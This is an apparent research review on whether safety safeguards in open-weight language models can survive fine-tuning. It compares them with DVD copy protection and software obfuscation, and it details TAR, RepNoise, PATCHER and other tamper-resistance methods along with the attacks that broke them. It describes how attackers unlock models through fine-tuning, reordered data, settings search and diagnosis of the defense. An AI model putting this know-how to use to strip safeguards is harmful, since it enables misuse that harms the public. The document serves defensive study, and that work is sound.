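Protection doesn't have to survive every attack if vendors can repair it. DVD designers learned this too late. Each DVD player came with the keys it needed to unscramble films, and its security rules were fixed when it left the factory. After attackers broke the system, software for copying films spread widely. Kocher and colleagues explain that the industry could not repair the system without making every existing player obsolete.

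Kocher and colleagues proposed putting the security code on the disc. The player would be a simple machine that ran whatever code came with the film, and the code would check the player and unscramble the picture only if it passed. When pirates found a weakness, the publisher could release its next films with code that closed it. Kocher and colleagues had a commercial interest in the proposal, since they worked for a company that sold security consulting and held patents on the idea, but the DVD is a good example of the problem they wanted to solve.

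Abrath and colleagues built a system that can renew an app's protection after its release. They remove pieces of the code before the app ships, and a server supplies those pieces while the app runs. The server can send different versions to different users, or replace a piece that the app has already downloaded. A script that an attacker wrote for one version may fail on the next, in which case the attacker has to redo part of the work. The system is limited to apps that are always online, such as video streaming apps.

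An open-weight model works offline, so the developer can put a better safeguard into the next model but cannot add it to copies of the last one. This limitation matters more for models than for films. The proposal for discs would not have protected films that pirates had already copied either, but copies of old films are no substitute for a new one. A new model probably has most of its predecessor's capabilities, so while unlocked copies of the predecessor circulate, a better safeguard on the new model protects only the capabilities that the old one lacked.

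Developers could try to keep some control by encrypting the weights and having the graphics processor decrypt them only after an authorized request. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* considers such schemes promising in concept but notes that nobody has demonstrated them on the largest models. They would also make protection depend on hardware, where DVD protection ran into trouble. Abrath and colleagues warn that a broken hardware defense is typically very hard or impossible to fix, which leaves every system that relies on it vulnerable.

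Collberg and colleagues concluded that the most secure option is to keep the program on the vendor's server and sell access to it. AI companies that don't release their weights do the same. Their advice is good for protecting a model, but it doesn't support the hope that developers can release the weights and keep the safeguards.

### Ratings against a limited attacker

A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand 15 minutes of attack by an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, use this rating to show how developers might make narrower claims about models. Since anyone can alter open weights in countless ways, a general claim of durability would have to hold against all of them. A developer can instead state which kinds of alteration a safeguard should withstand and test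 it against those.

For a model, the natural limit is computing power. A safeguard might be rated to withstand a certain number of fine-tuning steps, as the inventors of one method, TAR, claimed it could for up to 5,000. Buyers, insurers or regulators could then compare models, and a developer could truthfully claim to stop attackers with small budgets without claiming to stop a government.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a burglar usually works on someone else's premises. A fifteen-minute delay helps if a guard or the police may arrive in that time. Nobody interrupts a person who is fine-tuning a model at home, and after a failed attempt the attacker can start again from the original weights, losing only the computing time. A safeguard that withstands a limited amount of computing still stops some people, but fewer each year as computing gets cheaper.

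A rating also needs a standard test. The software protection industry, whose record is supposed to encourage model developers, has no generally accepted method for evaluating protections, according to Basile and colleagues. They also report that vendors often rely on keeping their methods secret, and that protection tools are expensive and opaque. In this respect, the optimist's case relies on the example of safe makers, because software vendors have not managed to develop such a test.

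Limited protection makes more sense when users don't intend to attack the model. Qi, Wei and colleagues distinguish the average case, in which an ordinary user may remove a safeguard by accident, from the worst case, in which the developer has to stop every adversary. They count a safeguard that survives harmless fine-tuning as progress, even if determined attackers can still get through. A school that adapts a model as a tutor, for example, would benefit from such a safeguard and would have no reason to work around it.

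Kocher and colleagues similarly argued that even protection that is fairly easy to break may deter casual copying and leave mainly professional piracy operations, which investigators and courts can pursue. For models, however, the people who persist after casual attackers give up may be the most dangerous. Qi, Wei and colleagues write that where a model could help cause critical harm, failing to stop adversarial misuse amounts to failing to prevent the harm.

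A rating could also matter in law. Qi, Wei and colleagues mention that policymakers are looking for ways to hold developers liable for harm that others do with their models. If the law required reasonable care, a developer would presumably have to prove only that it had taken the precautions a careful company would take, not that nobody could remove its safeguard. A good result on a recognized test would be evidence of such care.

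Such a duty would address a problem that Kocher and colleagues saw in the DVD industry. Player makers paid for security but gained nothing from it, and some appear to have deliberately let buyers turn off discs' regional restrictions with a secret sequence of buttons because this helped sales. Developers of open-weight models are in a similar position as long as other people bear the harm from misuse. Liability would give them a reason to spend more on safeguards, but it would not make the safeguards work. A developer could take every reasonable precaution and still see someone unlock the model within a day of its release.

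### One unlocked copy

Most protected products are available in many identical copies, so one successful attack can serve everyone. In *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, Biddle, England and colleagues assume that some fraction of users, possibly experts, will get past any protection on a widely distributed work. Others will then copy the result if it interests them, and fast networks will carry it to anyone who wants it. The four worked at Microsoft, which had an obvious interest in copy protection, but they still expected only short-term obstacles to such sharing.

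A safeguard that is too expensive for amateurs to remove protects against them only until someone with more money or skill publishes an unlocked copy. Suppose removing a safeguard costs $100,000, far more than most individuals would pay. Split among 1,000 users, the cost is $100 each, and if the person who did the work gives the result away, the others pay nothing. Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of unlocked versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss appeared after its release.

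Protection against accidents is the exception, because safeguards would still benefit careless users even if every determined attacker had a copy without them. A school that wants its AI tutor to refuse harmful requests will not download an unlocked version, however many are available.

When crackers broke a game's Denuvo protection in its release week, the game still kept about 80% of its revenue on average, so most customers evidently went on paying although a free copy was available. An optimist could expect most people to use the official version of a model too, out of convenience or respect for the law. That would meaningfully reduce the harm from common kinds of misuse, such as fraud or harassment, because this harm grows with the number of people involved. But for the worst kinds of misuse, a single user could do enormous damage even if everyone else kept the safeguards on.

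Authorities or hosting companies could also make unlocked copies harder to find. Biddle and colleagues describe how legal threats closed the early websites that offered free music, and how lawsuits then forced Napster, a file-sharing service with a central index, to block searches for copyrighted songs. Users moved to Gnutella, which had no central index that a court could shut down, but a tiny fraction of its computers supplied most of the files, which left the authorities some targets. Unlocked models are currently easy to find because Hugging Face openly hosts them, and it could take them down. That would probably deter casual users for a while, but not someone willing to search for a copy or to fine-tune the original.

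## The view that training can make a safeguard resist fine-tuning

Before releasing a model, a developer can fine-tune a copy as an attacker would, and then train the original until that kind of fine-tuning no longer works. The developer can simulate the attack because each step follows from the update rule of gradient descent, which the developer can compute too. A software vendor can't simulate an attack as easily, because a cracker's next step depends on what the cracker has understood so far.

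The rehearsal is a form of adversarial training, in which researchers train a model against attacks they generate themselves. Researchers had long used this method to protect models against misleading inputs. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a talk on a paper of the same name, Mazeika (2024) describes the newer version as adversarial training in which the adversary can change the model's weights instead of its inputs.

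The developer has to finish this training before releasing the model. *TamperBench* (2026), a test suite for such defenses, points out that a company that fine-tunes models for its customers can also intervene during fine-tuning or repair the model afterwards. The developer can't do either to a copy on someone else's machine.

### Self-destructing models and representation noising

The idea goes back to *Self-Destructing Models*, by Peter Henderson and four colleagues at Stanford. They wanted a model that would give an attacker no head start on a harmful task, and they defined the head start as

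head start = best score from the released model − best score from a random model

The attacker fine-tunes both models on the same examples, and the random model starts with untrained weights. "Best" means the attacker can try many training settings and keep the most successful. If the head start is zero or less, the attacker might as well train a model from scratch.

Their algorithm has two nested loops. In the inner loop, a simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task for several steps. The outer loop then changes the original weights so that the copy would still do badly after those steps. A second term in the outer loop keeps the model good at a task the developer wants to preserve.

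Henderson and colleagues tried this on a very small version of BERT, an early language model, using short professional biographies. The model was supposed to recognize a person's profession but resist anyone who fine-tuned it to recognize gender. They replaced all pronouns with "they", because otherwise even a random model could learn the gender task from ten examples. Even when the attacker could try 50 combinations of settings, the defended model did about as badly on gender as a random model, whatever the number of examples, and it still recognized professions. A simpler method, which removed information about gender without simulating any fine-tuning, gave no protection. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning was enough, although the attacker could fine-tune for up to 1,000.

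If rehearsing short attacks during training generally protected against much longer ones, developers would have enough compute to use the method on large models. The experiment is weak evidence that it does, since sorting biographies into two groups is far simpler than answering questions about weapons. The developer also had to know the harmful task in advance and have examples of it.

In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) set four conditions for a successful defense. Harmful fine-tuning should take more steps than the attacker can run, and this should also hold for harmful examples the defender never saw. The model should remain as useful as before, and people should still be able to fine-tune it for harmless purposes.

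Their own method, RepNoise, does not simulate an attack. It starts from evidence that ordinary safety training leaves harmful material in the network and merely routes around it, so that fine-tuning can quickly bring it back. RepNoise tries to remove this material from every layer, with a loss in three parts:

loss = loss on harmless text + α × distance from noise − β × loss on harmful text

The first part preserves general ability. The middle part pushes the activations on harmful text toward random noise, which should leave fine-tuning little to build on. The last part has a minus sign, so training makes harmful text less likely. α and β set how much the last two parts count. Rosati and colleagues ran six attacks of varying strength on the smallest Llama 2 chat model. An automatic grader scored the undefended model's harmfulness at 0.05 before the attacks and between 0.47 and 0.74 after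 them. With RepNoise, harmfulness after the attacks stayed between 0.08 and 0.13, and the MMLU score fell only from 46% to 45%. Without the noise part, harmfulness reached 0.77. The defense also worked against kinds of harm left out of its training, as long as the examples came from the same collection. It failed on harmful questions from another collection, and Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks can defeat it.

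### How TAR rehearses an attack

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied the nested loops to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with eight billion parameters. They call their method TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance. To keep the model from giving out hazardous knowledge of biology, it works as follows:

1. The developer applies an ordinary safeguard. Here, training pushes the model's activations on hazardous text toward random vectors.
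2. In the inner loop, the developer copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on hazardous text for 64 steps.
3. At regular points in this run, the developer measures how far the copy is from being safe and computes the gradient of that measure.
4. In the outer loop, the developer uses these gradients to update the original weights, together with a gradient that protects general ability, and discards the copy.
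5. The developer repeats steps 2 to 4 with varying simulated attacks, 750 times in this case, and releases the resulting weights.

The outer loop looks for the weights θ that make the following sum as small as possible:

λ_TR × E[L_TR(attack(θ), D_TR)] + λ_retain × L_retain(θ, D_retain)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The weights that the developer will release |
| attack(θ) | The same weights after a simulated attack |
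| E | The average over the simulated attacks |
| D_TR | Text on the hazardous subject |
| L_TR | The tamper-resistance loss, which is low if the model is still safe after the attack |
| D_retain | Harmless text |
| L_retain | The retain loss, which is low if the model still handles harmless text well |
| λ_TR, λ_retain | Numbers that set how much each term counts |

The first term is computed only from the model after an attack, and the second only from the model before one. The retain loss is the usual loss for predicting harmless text plus a penalty for any change since step 1 in the model's activations on that text.

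The exact gradient of the first term depends on how a small change in θ alters all 64 steps of the attack. TAR avoids calculating this by treating the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. Suppose a weight is 2, a simulated attack moves it to 3, and the slope of the tamper-resistance loss at 3 is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the developer lowers the original weight to 1.95, assuming the next attack would again add 1 and end at 2.95. This is an approximation, because the next attack will take a somewhat different path.

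### Why maximizing entropy worked better

An obvious choice for the tamper-resistance loss is the negative of the attacker's loss, so that the defender's loss falls as the attacker's rises. Henderson and colleagues used this loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried it on Llama 3, the attacker's loss rose sharply in the first few steps of each simulated attack but stayed low at later steps.

A high loss at the start does little to help the defender, because a few more steps of fine-tuning bring it down, as in the toy model with one weight. To stop an attack, the defender has to keep the loss high throughout fine-tuning.

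Tamirisa and colleagues therefore maximized the entropy of the attacked model's predictions, a measure of how unsure it is about the next token:

entropy = −sum of p × log p over all possible tokens

With four possible tokens, entropy is highest, at about 1.39, when each has a probability of 25%. If the model instead gives 99.7% to one wrong token and 0.1% to each of the others, including the right one, the attacker's loss is high, at 6.9, but the entropy is only about 0.02. A defender who maximizes the attacker's loss can therefore succeed by making the model confidently wrong, which a few steps of fine-tuning may correct. High entropy requires the probability to remain spread across several tokens after the attack. This also rules out a low loss for the attacker, since a low loss requires high confidence in the right token.

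With entropy as the target, the attacker's loss eventually stayed high at all 64 steps of the simulated attack. Mazeika, who works at the Center for AI Safety and helped lead the project, called it "crazy and surprising" that the method worked on large language models.

### TAR's published results

Tamirisa and colleagues attacked the finished model with 26 kinds of fine-tuning, varying the data, the training settings and the number of steps. They also tested versions of the model with only part of the defense. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, where guessing scores 25%, and on MMLU subjects unrelated to the hazard.

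| Version | MMLU before attacks | WMDP biology before attacks | WMDP biology after attacks (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Initial safeguard only | 59.7% | 27.3% | 61.6% |
| Simulated attacks only | 62.5% | 47.3% | 35.5% |
| Both (TAR) | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

The initial safeguard alone hid the knowledge well until someone fine-tuned the model. Nearly all the resistance to fine-tuning came from the simulated attacks. In the version with no initial safeguard, hostile fine-tuning lowered the biology score from 47.3% to 35.5%. This makes sense because the tamper-resistance loss only penalizes what the model can do after an attack.

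An average of 35.2% suggests that most attacks recovered little, since O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on these questions. But an attacker who tries 26 methods will keep the best result, not the average. In the first version of the paper, which used 28 attacks, two that relied on a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute still succeeded.

TAR lowered the model's MMLU score by 12.6 points, to about that of the mid-sized Llama 2 model from 2023, which has 13 billion parameters. Casper and colleagues argue that future work has to balance removing harmful abilities and preserving harmless ones better, so that safer models stay competitive. A developer who has to choose between TAR and a competitive model may well leave TAR out.

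TAR did protect against attacks longer than the ones simulated during its training. In one test, the attacker's loss stayed high for all 1,000 steps, whereas for a model protected with LLMU, the older unlearning method, it fell far enough to suggest recovery in fewer than 20. When Tamirisa and colleagues compared simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, the attacker's loss stayed high for longer with each increase, so a developer can make a model more resistant by using more computing time.

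*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* at first claimed in its abstract that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". The February 2025 revision and the version in the conference proceedings changed "thousands" to "hundreds". By the time of that revision, an outside re-test had shown that the outcome depended on the order of the attacker's examples. Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed this and traced part of the problem to a software bug that made their tests reuse orders from the attacks rehearsed in training. In their corrected tests, the protection held consistently for 500 steps and varied after that.

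An earlier version of TAR had failed against one kind of attack. Tamirisa and colleagues added a short version of that attack to the rehearsals, and the biology score after such attacks fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. The average over all 26 attacks also fell, from 44.9% to 35.2%. Developers can evidently repair a weakness once they know about it. The result also shows how much the defense depends on which attacks developers think to rehearse, and they can't add new ones after release.

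Ordinary users could still adapt the model. Fine-tuning on economics texts raised accuracy on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7%, while the biology score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. But when TAR blocked an attack, the attacked model also lost much of its general ability. An honest user whose data happened to include some of the blocked material could therefore damage the model.

TAR did much less for refusals. Here the tamper-resistance loss rewards the model for still preferring a refusal to a harmful answer after the simulated attack. Across five attacks, an average of 63.9% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the standard Llama 3 model. The score on a conversation test fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. The gain was probably small partly because this loss, unlike the entropy loss, does not force the attacker's loss to stay flat. Refusals may also be harder to protect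 because the model has to keep the knowledge it declines to share.

### Defenses of 2025 and 2026

*Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) takes the 2022 proposal's name more literally. Its method, SEAM, links harmful and harmless tasks during training, so that updates that teach the model a harmful task also ruin its performance on everything else. Weak attacks therefore achieve little, and strong ones make the model useless. The paper reports that this worked against a range of attacks, including some that took the defense into account. It leaves to future work the most important attacks, in which the fine-tuner trains the model on a harmful task while deliberately preserving its general ability.

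Rehearsing longer attacks is an obvious way to improve on TAR, but TAR runs a new simulated attack for every update of the original weights. In June 2026 a team from Tsinghua University and other institutions proposed a cheaper way, in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026). Their method, PATCHER, fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples for 300 steps and records the total change in each weight, which they call the attack vector, δ. It then trains the original weights on safe answers for 1,000 updates, with the loss

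loss = α × L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × L(θ)

L is the loss on safe answers to harmful requests. The first term trains the model to give these answers even with the attack vector added to its weights, and the second trains it to give them without the vector. The team set α to 0.5, so the two terms counted equally. PATCHER computes a new attack vector after every 1,000 updates and runs this cycle 15 times. Each simulated attack takes 300 steps, for a total of 4,500. Running a new attack for each of the 15,000 updates would have taken 4.5 million steps.

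The team also derived a limit on how far the gradient used in training can stray from the ideal one. For small learning rates it is approximately

relative error ≤ η × [a × T_test + b × (T_test − T_train)]

where η is the learning rate, T_test the number of steps in the real attack, T_train the number in the rehearsal, and a and b are constants. Longer rehearsals shrink the second term, although the first remains however long they are. Reusing an attack vector adds an error proportional to η², which is tiny when η is small. In the experiments, lengthening the rehearsals from 50 to 300 steps helped a great deal, and further increases helped less.

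To test the defense, the team fine-tuned models on a mixture of harmful examples and math problems for 2,000 steps. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the models then answered on three standard test sets.

| Requests | Qwen2.5-1.5B, ordinary safety training | Qwen2.5-1.5B, PATCHER | Llama3-8B, ordinary safety training | Llama3-8B, PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 56.0% | 18.2% | 90.7% | 56.4% |
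| BeaverTails | 38.8% | 18.1% | 48.3% | 26.0% |
| HEx-PHI | 58.6% | 26.5% | 91.3% | 55.5% |

PATCHER cut harmful answers on the smaller model by 53% to 68%. In the same tests, TAR did worse than ordinary safety training. Llama 3, the more capable of the two models, still answered more than half of the requests in two of the three sets with PATCHER.

The size of the improvement also depends on which model grades the answers. For the main figures, the only grader was Qwen3-Max. When four other models graded the smaller model's answers, PATCHER still did better, but the average share of harmful answers fell by only about a quarter. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the grader, for example, it fell from 21.6% to 16.9%.

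PATCHER also protected less well against unfamiliar data. After fine-tuning on one set of harmful examples not used in the rehearsals, the smaller model answered 71.4% of the AdvBench requests, compared with 76.1% with ordinary safety training instead of PATCHER. The team concedes that some changes to the attacker's training method weaken the defense considerably, and suggests rehearsing against more varied attacks.

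Other recent methods prepare a model for attack without running a full one. Vaccine disturbs the model's activations during safety training so that it learns to stay safe when later fine-tuning shifts them. Booster simulates a single harmful update and trains the model to be less sensitive to it. In the PATCHER team's tests on the smaller model, neither did better overall than ordinary safety training, though tests run by a competing team may not show either method at its best. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) combines the two in one training procedure, mainly for companies that fine-tune models for customers. AntiDote (2025) trains a second network to generate harmful changes to the weights while the model learns to withstand them.

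### What a working defense would require of attackers

If one of these defenses held up, an attacker who fine-tuned the released model in the usual way would fail. With TAR, the loss would barely fall, and with SEAM, the model would stop being useful. The attacker would know that something had gone wrong, but not necessarily what. A way around one defense might not work on the other, so they would have to diagnose the safeguard, as a cracker does with a protected program.

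This might still be easier than cracking software. Commercial vendors often keep their methods secret, whereas the methods and code for RepNoise, TAR and PATCHER are public. An attacker who knew which defense a developer had used could read how it works. Developers could keep their choice of defense secret, but outsiders would then find it harder to check their claims.

An attacker might also avoid diagnosis by trying many training settings until one worked. Henderson and colleagues allowed for this by letting their attacker keep the best of 50 attempts. A defense therefore has to make such a search unaffordable. Tamirisa and colleagues similarly limit their claims by assuming an attacker with a modest computing budget, since someone who could pay for a large part of the original training could build an unprotected model instead. They expect attackers to get around tamper resistance eventually,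 and see its value in raising the initial cost.

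## How much crackers must understand to break software protection

Diagnosing a model's safeguard is comparable to cracking a program only if crackers have to understand a protection before they can defeat it. Software vendors who rely on obfuscation assume that they do. Researchers have tested this assumption by studying how professionals attack protected programs and by timing students as they worked on clear and obfuscated code.

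### Professional attackers at work

*How Professional Hackers Understand Protected Code while Performing Attack Tasks* (Ceccato, Tonella and colleagues, 2017) analyzed attacks on three apps as part of the EU-funded Aspire project. Each app came from a large security company, whose experts chose the protections they thought would work best for it.

| Company | App | Lines of code before protection | Attackers' task |
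|---|---|---|---|
| Nagravision | Media player | 6,487 | Break a DRM protection |
| SafeNet | License manager | 58,283 | Forge a valid license key |
| Gemalto | One-time password system | 338,103 | Log in without valid credentials |

The attackers were penetration testers, whom companies hire to look for weaknesses in their products, and some of the companies' own analysts. Each team worked on its app full-time for 30 days. The security firms did not allow video or screen recording, so the evidence is the reports the teams wrote at the end. Seven academics read the reports independently and attached 459 comments describing what the attackers were doing. They then met twice and agreed on a set of concepts and how these were related.

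According to the resulting account, attackers first analyze the program to find the small part worth attacking. They then use their knowledge of how such protections usually work to form a hypothesis about this one, and check it with further analysis. One team built a simpler program with a similar protection so it could study the protection separately. Teams also learned from failures. When the team attacking the media player could not attach a debugger, it noticed that another process was already tracing the player, which suggested a deliberate defense against debuggers.

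The attackers rarely undid a protection, because they considered it difficult and laborious to turn obfuscated code back into readable code. They preferred to manipulate the running program while the protection was still in place. For example, if a program decrypted part of its own code before running it, they could intercept the decrypted code and ignore the encryption. But they still had to identify the protection and work out where to intervene.

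In *A New Framework of Software Obfuscation Evaluation Criteria*, De Sutter (2025) agrees that attackers rarely deobfuscate a program completely. They may want to find some data or a particular function, extract a piece of code, or understand the program, and only the last requires broad understanding. A cracker may therefore understand one license check in detail while knowing almost nothing about the rest of the program.

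In 2018, Ceccato and colleagues added a public challenge to the study. They published eight small programs, each of which checked a secret 64-character key, and offered €200 to the first person to break each one. One amateur broke five of them and explained by email how he did it. The researchers attached another 265 comments to his account. Of the 169 concepts they used in the two experiments, 70 appeared in both, including identifying the protection and forming hypotheses about it. The amateur did more by hand and reused strategies that had worked on earlier challenges, while the professionals spent more time preparing tools to make their attacks repeatable.

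This research is better evidence of how crackers use understanding than of how often they need it. The academics were looking for understanding, because they were instructed to mark sentences relevant to how hackers understand code and to describe each activity as a form of code understanding. The teams also didn't report how they divided their time. Ceccato and colleagues acknowledge that three teams and one amateur are too few for general conclusions.

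### Timing people on obfuscated code

Controlled experiments can show more directly whether attackers need to understand the code. Obfuscation leaves a program's behavior unchanged, so it should hardly slow down an attacker who can work without understanding the code.

In *A family of experiments to assess the effectiveness and efficiency*, Ceccato, Di Penta and colleagues (2013) gave 74 students from four universities two Java programs of just over 1,000 lines each, a racing game and a chat program. In the comprehension tasks, the students had to find something in the code, such as where the game counts laps. In the change tasks, they had to make small cracks, such as giving a car unlimited fuel. The two forms of obfuscation were identifier renaming, which replaces the names of variables and functions with meaningless ones, and opaque predicates, which add branches of code that never run.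 The table covers the three experiments that compared obfuscated with clear code, and the times are averages for correct answers only.

| Students | Obfuscation | Task | Correct, clear code | Correct, obfuscated | Minutes, clear code | Minutes, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 master's | Renaming | Comprehension | 61% | 40% | 7.4 | 19.0 |
| 10 master's | Renaming | Change | 83% | 40% | 11.4 | 14.8 |
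| 22 doctoral | Renaming | Comprehension | 61% | 61% | 4.8 | 12.5 |
| 22 doctoral | Renaming | Change | 87% | 60% | 4.5 | 9.9 |
| 16 master's | Opaque predicates | Comprehension | 63% | 68% | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| 16 master's | Opaque predicates | Change | 66% | 79% | 5.6 | 8.6 |

Renaming more than doubled the time students needed for comprehension tasks and made them considerably less likely to succeed at changing the program. Opaque predicates slowed the changes but didn't prevent them, and their small effect on comprehension could be due to chance. The students probably relied on names to find the right part of the program, and a cracker must find the code that controls the fuel gauge to stop it from falling.

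A different kind of obfuscation caused a much larger delay. Viticchié, Regano and colleagues (2017), in *Assessment of Source Code Obfuscation Techniques*, tested a method that merges several variables into one. The values 3 and 5, for example, become the single number 21,474,836,483, which is 3 + 5 × 2³². Fifteen students attacked two lottery programs, but the analysis excluded one student's times because they were so unusual. Finding the winning numbers hidden in the first program took an average of 6.5 minutes with clear code and 56.4 minutes with obfuscated code. Forcing the second program to draw only numbers from 1 to 20 took an average of 30.0 and 94.6 minutes, respectively. These averages include failed attempts.

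Obfuscation reduced the number of successful attacks per minute by a factor of about six. Nine of 13 attempts succeeded on clear code and six of 14 on obfuscated code, but the sample was too small to rule out chance for that difference. With obfuscated code, the students spent more of their time running the program and used the debugger more. Viticchié and colleagues infer that the students could no longer learn enough from reading the code, so they tried to understand the program by watching it run.

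More recent experiments have been larger. Regano and colleagues had 152 master's students look for bugs in three small C programs, including a tic-tac-toe game that turned the player's wins into losses. Each bug was trivial to fix once students found it, so the task mostly tested comprehension. The programs were protected by one or both of two versions of control flow flattening, which hides the order in which blocks of code run.

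With both layers, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) were more than five times lower than with the weaker version alone, and almost three times lower than with the stronger. In the program that grew most, from 219 lines to 1,024, only 33% of students found and fixed the bug. Students who succeeded despite both layers took only about six minutes (14%) longer on average, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The real delay may well be longer, because anyone who needed more than the allotted 70 minutes counted as a failure. The experiment also can't show how much obfuscation slows attackers compared with clear code, because the students saw clear code only in a warm-up task.

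In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), 50 undergraduates predicted the output of short functions in Python and JavaScript. They were right 40.5% of the time with the original code and 31.1% of the time with code obfuscated by both renaming and altered control flow. Obfuscation added about a minute to an average of 140 seconds per question. Renaming alone lowered accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, compared with 6.3 for altered control flow.

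The 2013 experiments had found renaming to be the more effective protection. The difference may be due to the tasks, since names help more with searching a program of 1,000 lines than with following a function of fewer than 15. The newer task is also less like cracking, because Nguyen and colleagues did not let the students run code, while a cracker can usually run a function to see its output.

Evidence of this kind is still scarce. Zhang and colleagues searched the literature from all years and found only 31 separate experiments and surveys on how people reverse-engineer software, 14 of which were designed to measure the strength of protections. Most participants in the experiments above were students with little or no training in reverse engineering, so the size of the delays is a poor guide to how long a commercial protection would hold up an expert. But several kinds of obfuscation made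 people slower or less successful in experiments with different programs and tasks, as one would expect if cracking usually depends on understanding the program.

### Attacks that need little understanding

The clearest exception is recording a film as it plays. The player has to display the picture however well it hides its key, so someone with a camera can film the screen. The copy may look worse, but making it requires no knowledge of the encryption.

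A pirate can get around a film's copy protection by recording the film as it plays, because the film itself is what the pirate wants. A recording of someone playing a game is not a working game, so a pirate who wants to play still has to deal with the license check. Recording a model's answers doesn't get around its refusals either, because a model that refuses never produces the answer the user wants.

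Some attacks on encryption also require little understanding. Vendors of DRM and payment apps use white-box cryptography, which mixes a secret key into a program's calculations so that even someone who watches the program run cannot easily extract the key. In 2015, Joppe Bos and three colleagues introduced differential computation analysis, which adapts a statistical method for attacking smart cards. It records a program's memory activity over many runs and searches the records for patterns that depend on the key. The team recovered keys from several publicly available programs without reverse-engineering them or knowing how they hid the keys.

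With this method, the attacker has to know which standard cipher the program uses, but instead of studying the particular design, they can have a computer make and compare measurements. A correct guess about part of the key fits the traces better than a wrong one, so the attacker can tell when that part is right. The professionals in the Aspire project also used statistical and correlation analysis, but the amateur in the public challenge did not.

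Other tools extract secrets by treating a program's input as an unknown and solving for a value that the program accepts. Such a tool may find a secret without producing code that a person could read. Researchers have traditionally tried to separate a protection's effect on human readers from its effect on automated attacks, and De Sutter points out that these tools make that hard to do.

The amateur who won the public challenge succeeded once with brute force, trying possibilities until one worked. He called this "the simplest thing possible". The search was quick only because the encryption processed the data in separate blocks of 16 bytes. Running the search required no understanding, but he had to understand the encryption well enough to recognize that a search would be feasible.

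Most people who use cracked software know nothing about its protection. Ceccato and colleagues describe a crack as a small program that contains the attacker's knowledge and bypasses the protection automatically, so one person's success can affect every copy. The same is true of unlocked models. Software and models differ for the first attacker, who usually has to study a program but not a model with ordinary refusal training.

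### AI tools for reverse engineering

AI can do some of the understanding for the cracker. In the 1990s, researchers considered renaming irreversible because the obfuscated program no longer contains the original names. De Sutter notes that machine learning can now supply meaningful names that help a reverse engineer, even if they aren't the original ones. This weakens the protection that caused the students in 2013 the most trouble. Regano and colleagues cite research in which language models deobfuscate code automatically, although defenders can use the same kind of model to produce obfuscated code.

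It is harder to say how much AI assistants reduce the effort of cracking, because none of the student experiments compared people working with and without one. Nguyen and colleagues prohibited language models, and the earlier experiments took place before capable assistants existed. Their results probably overstate how long the same obfuscation would delay someone using a current AI system, but they can't be used to estimate by how much.

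An AI agent that finds a license check by reading code and testing hypotheses still has to diagnose the protection, but the person who gives it the task may understand no more than someone who downloads a finished crack. If such agents become cheap and reliable enough, a cracker's lack of expertise will matter much less, and the cost of an attack will depend mainly on computing time, as it already does in fine-tuning.

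### Pass or fail, and a direction of improvement

Crackers usually understand the protection they break. Those who don't can sometimes copy the output or someone else's work. Otherwise, attacks with little understanding tend to succeed when a computer can measure whether a guess is getting closer.

The keys in the public challenge show how much this matters. Each had 64 characters, and each character could be a capital letter, a small letter or a digit, which makes 62 possibilities. If a program says only whether the whole key is right, an attacker who guesses blindly faces

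62⁶⁴ ≈ 5 × 10¹¹⁴ possible keys

No computer could try them all. But if the program also revealed how many characters at the start of the key were correct, the attacker could settle one character at a time, with at most

62 × 64 = 3,968 guesses

The key is the same length in both cases, and the attacker knows just as little about the program. The only difference is that the attacker can now see when an attempt partly succeeds.

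A license check usually returns only pass or fail. Crackers can get more information by watching the program run, with debuggers and statistical analysis, but they have to find a measurement related to the secret, and that search is much of their work.

Someone who fine-tunes a model has such a measurement from the start, the loss, and the gradient adds the direction in which to change each weight. Estimating the gradient from the loss alone, by changing one weight at a time, would take about eight billion trials per training step for a model with eight billion weights. Training software calculates the whole gradient at once, with roughly as much computation as running the model a few times.

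This advantage depends on gradient descent reducing the attacker's loss. Methods such as TAR try to keep that loss high throughout training. An attacker facing such a defense is in a position more like a cracker's, but can still use the loss to score each failed attempt.

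## How tamper-resistant training was broken: repetition, search or diagnosis

Since 2024, independent researchers have attacked RepNoise, TAR and similar defenses, mostly with success. Their attacks required very different amounts of knowledge about the defenses. Some researchers repeated an attack that a defense's developers had already tried, or ran it for longer. Others automatically tried many training settings and kept the ones that worked. One team also diagnosed why an attack kept failing and changed it accordingly, as a software cracker would. Repetition and search count as blind removal because neither requires any understanding of how the defense works.

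### Running the same attack again

In December 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues re-tested RepNoise, which pushes a model's activations on harmful text toward noise, and TAR, which rehearses attacks during training. They attacked the models that the inventors had released, using the inventors' own code, data and settings. For RepNoise, they changed only the order of the attacker's examples. The inventors' code had always used the same order, and nothing else in the test was random, so every run would have given the same result. Qi, Wei and colleagues ran each attack five times, with a different random order each time.

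The harmfulness figures in the RepNoise paper were accurate, since they fell within the range of the five runs. But in two of the tested conditions, the worst of the five runs left the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended Llama 2 after the same attack.

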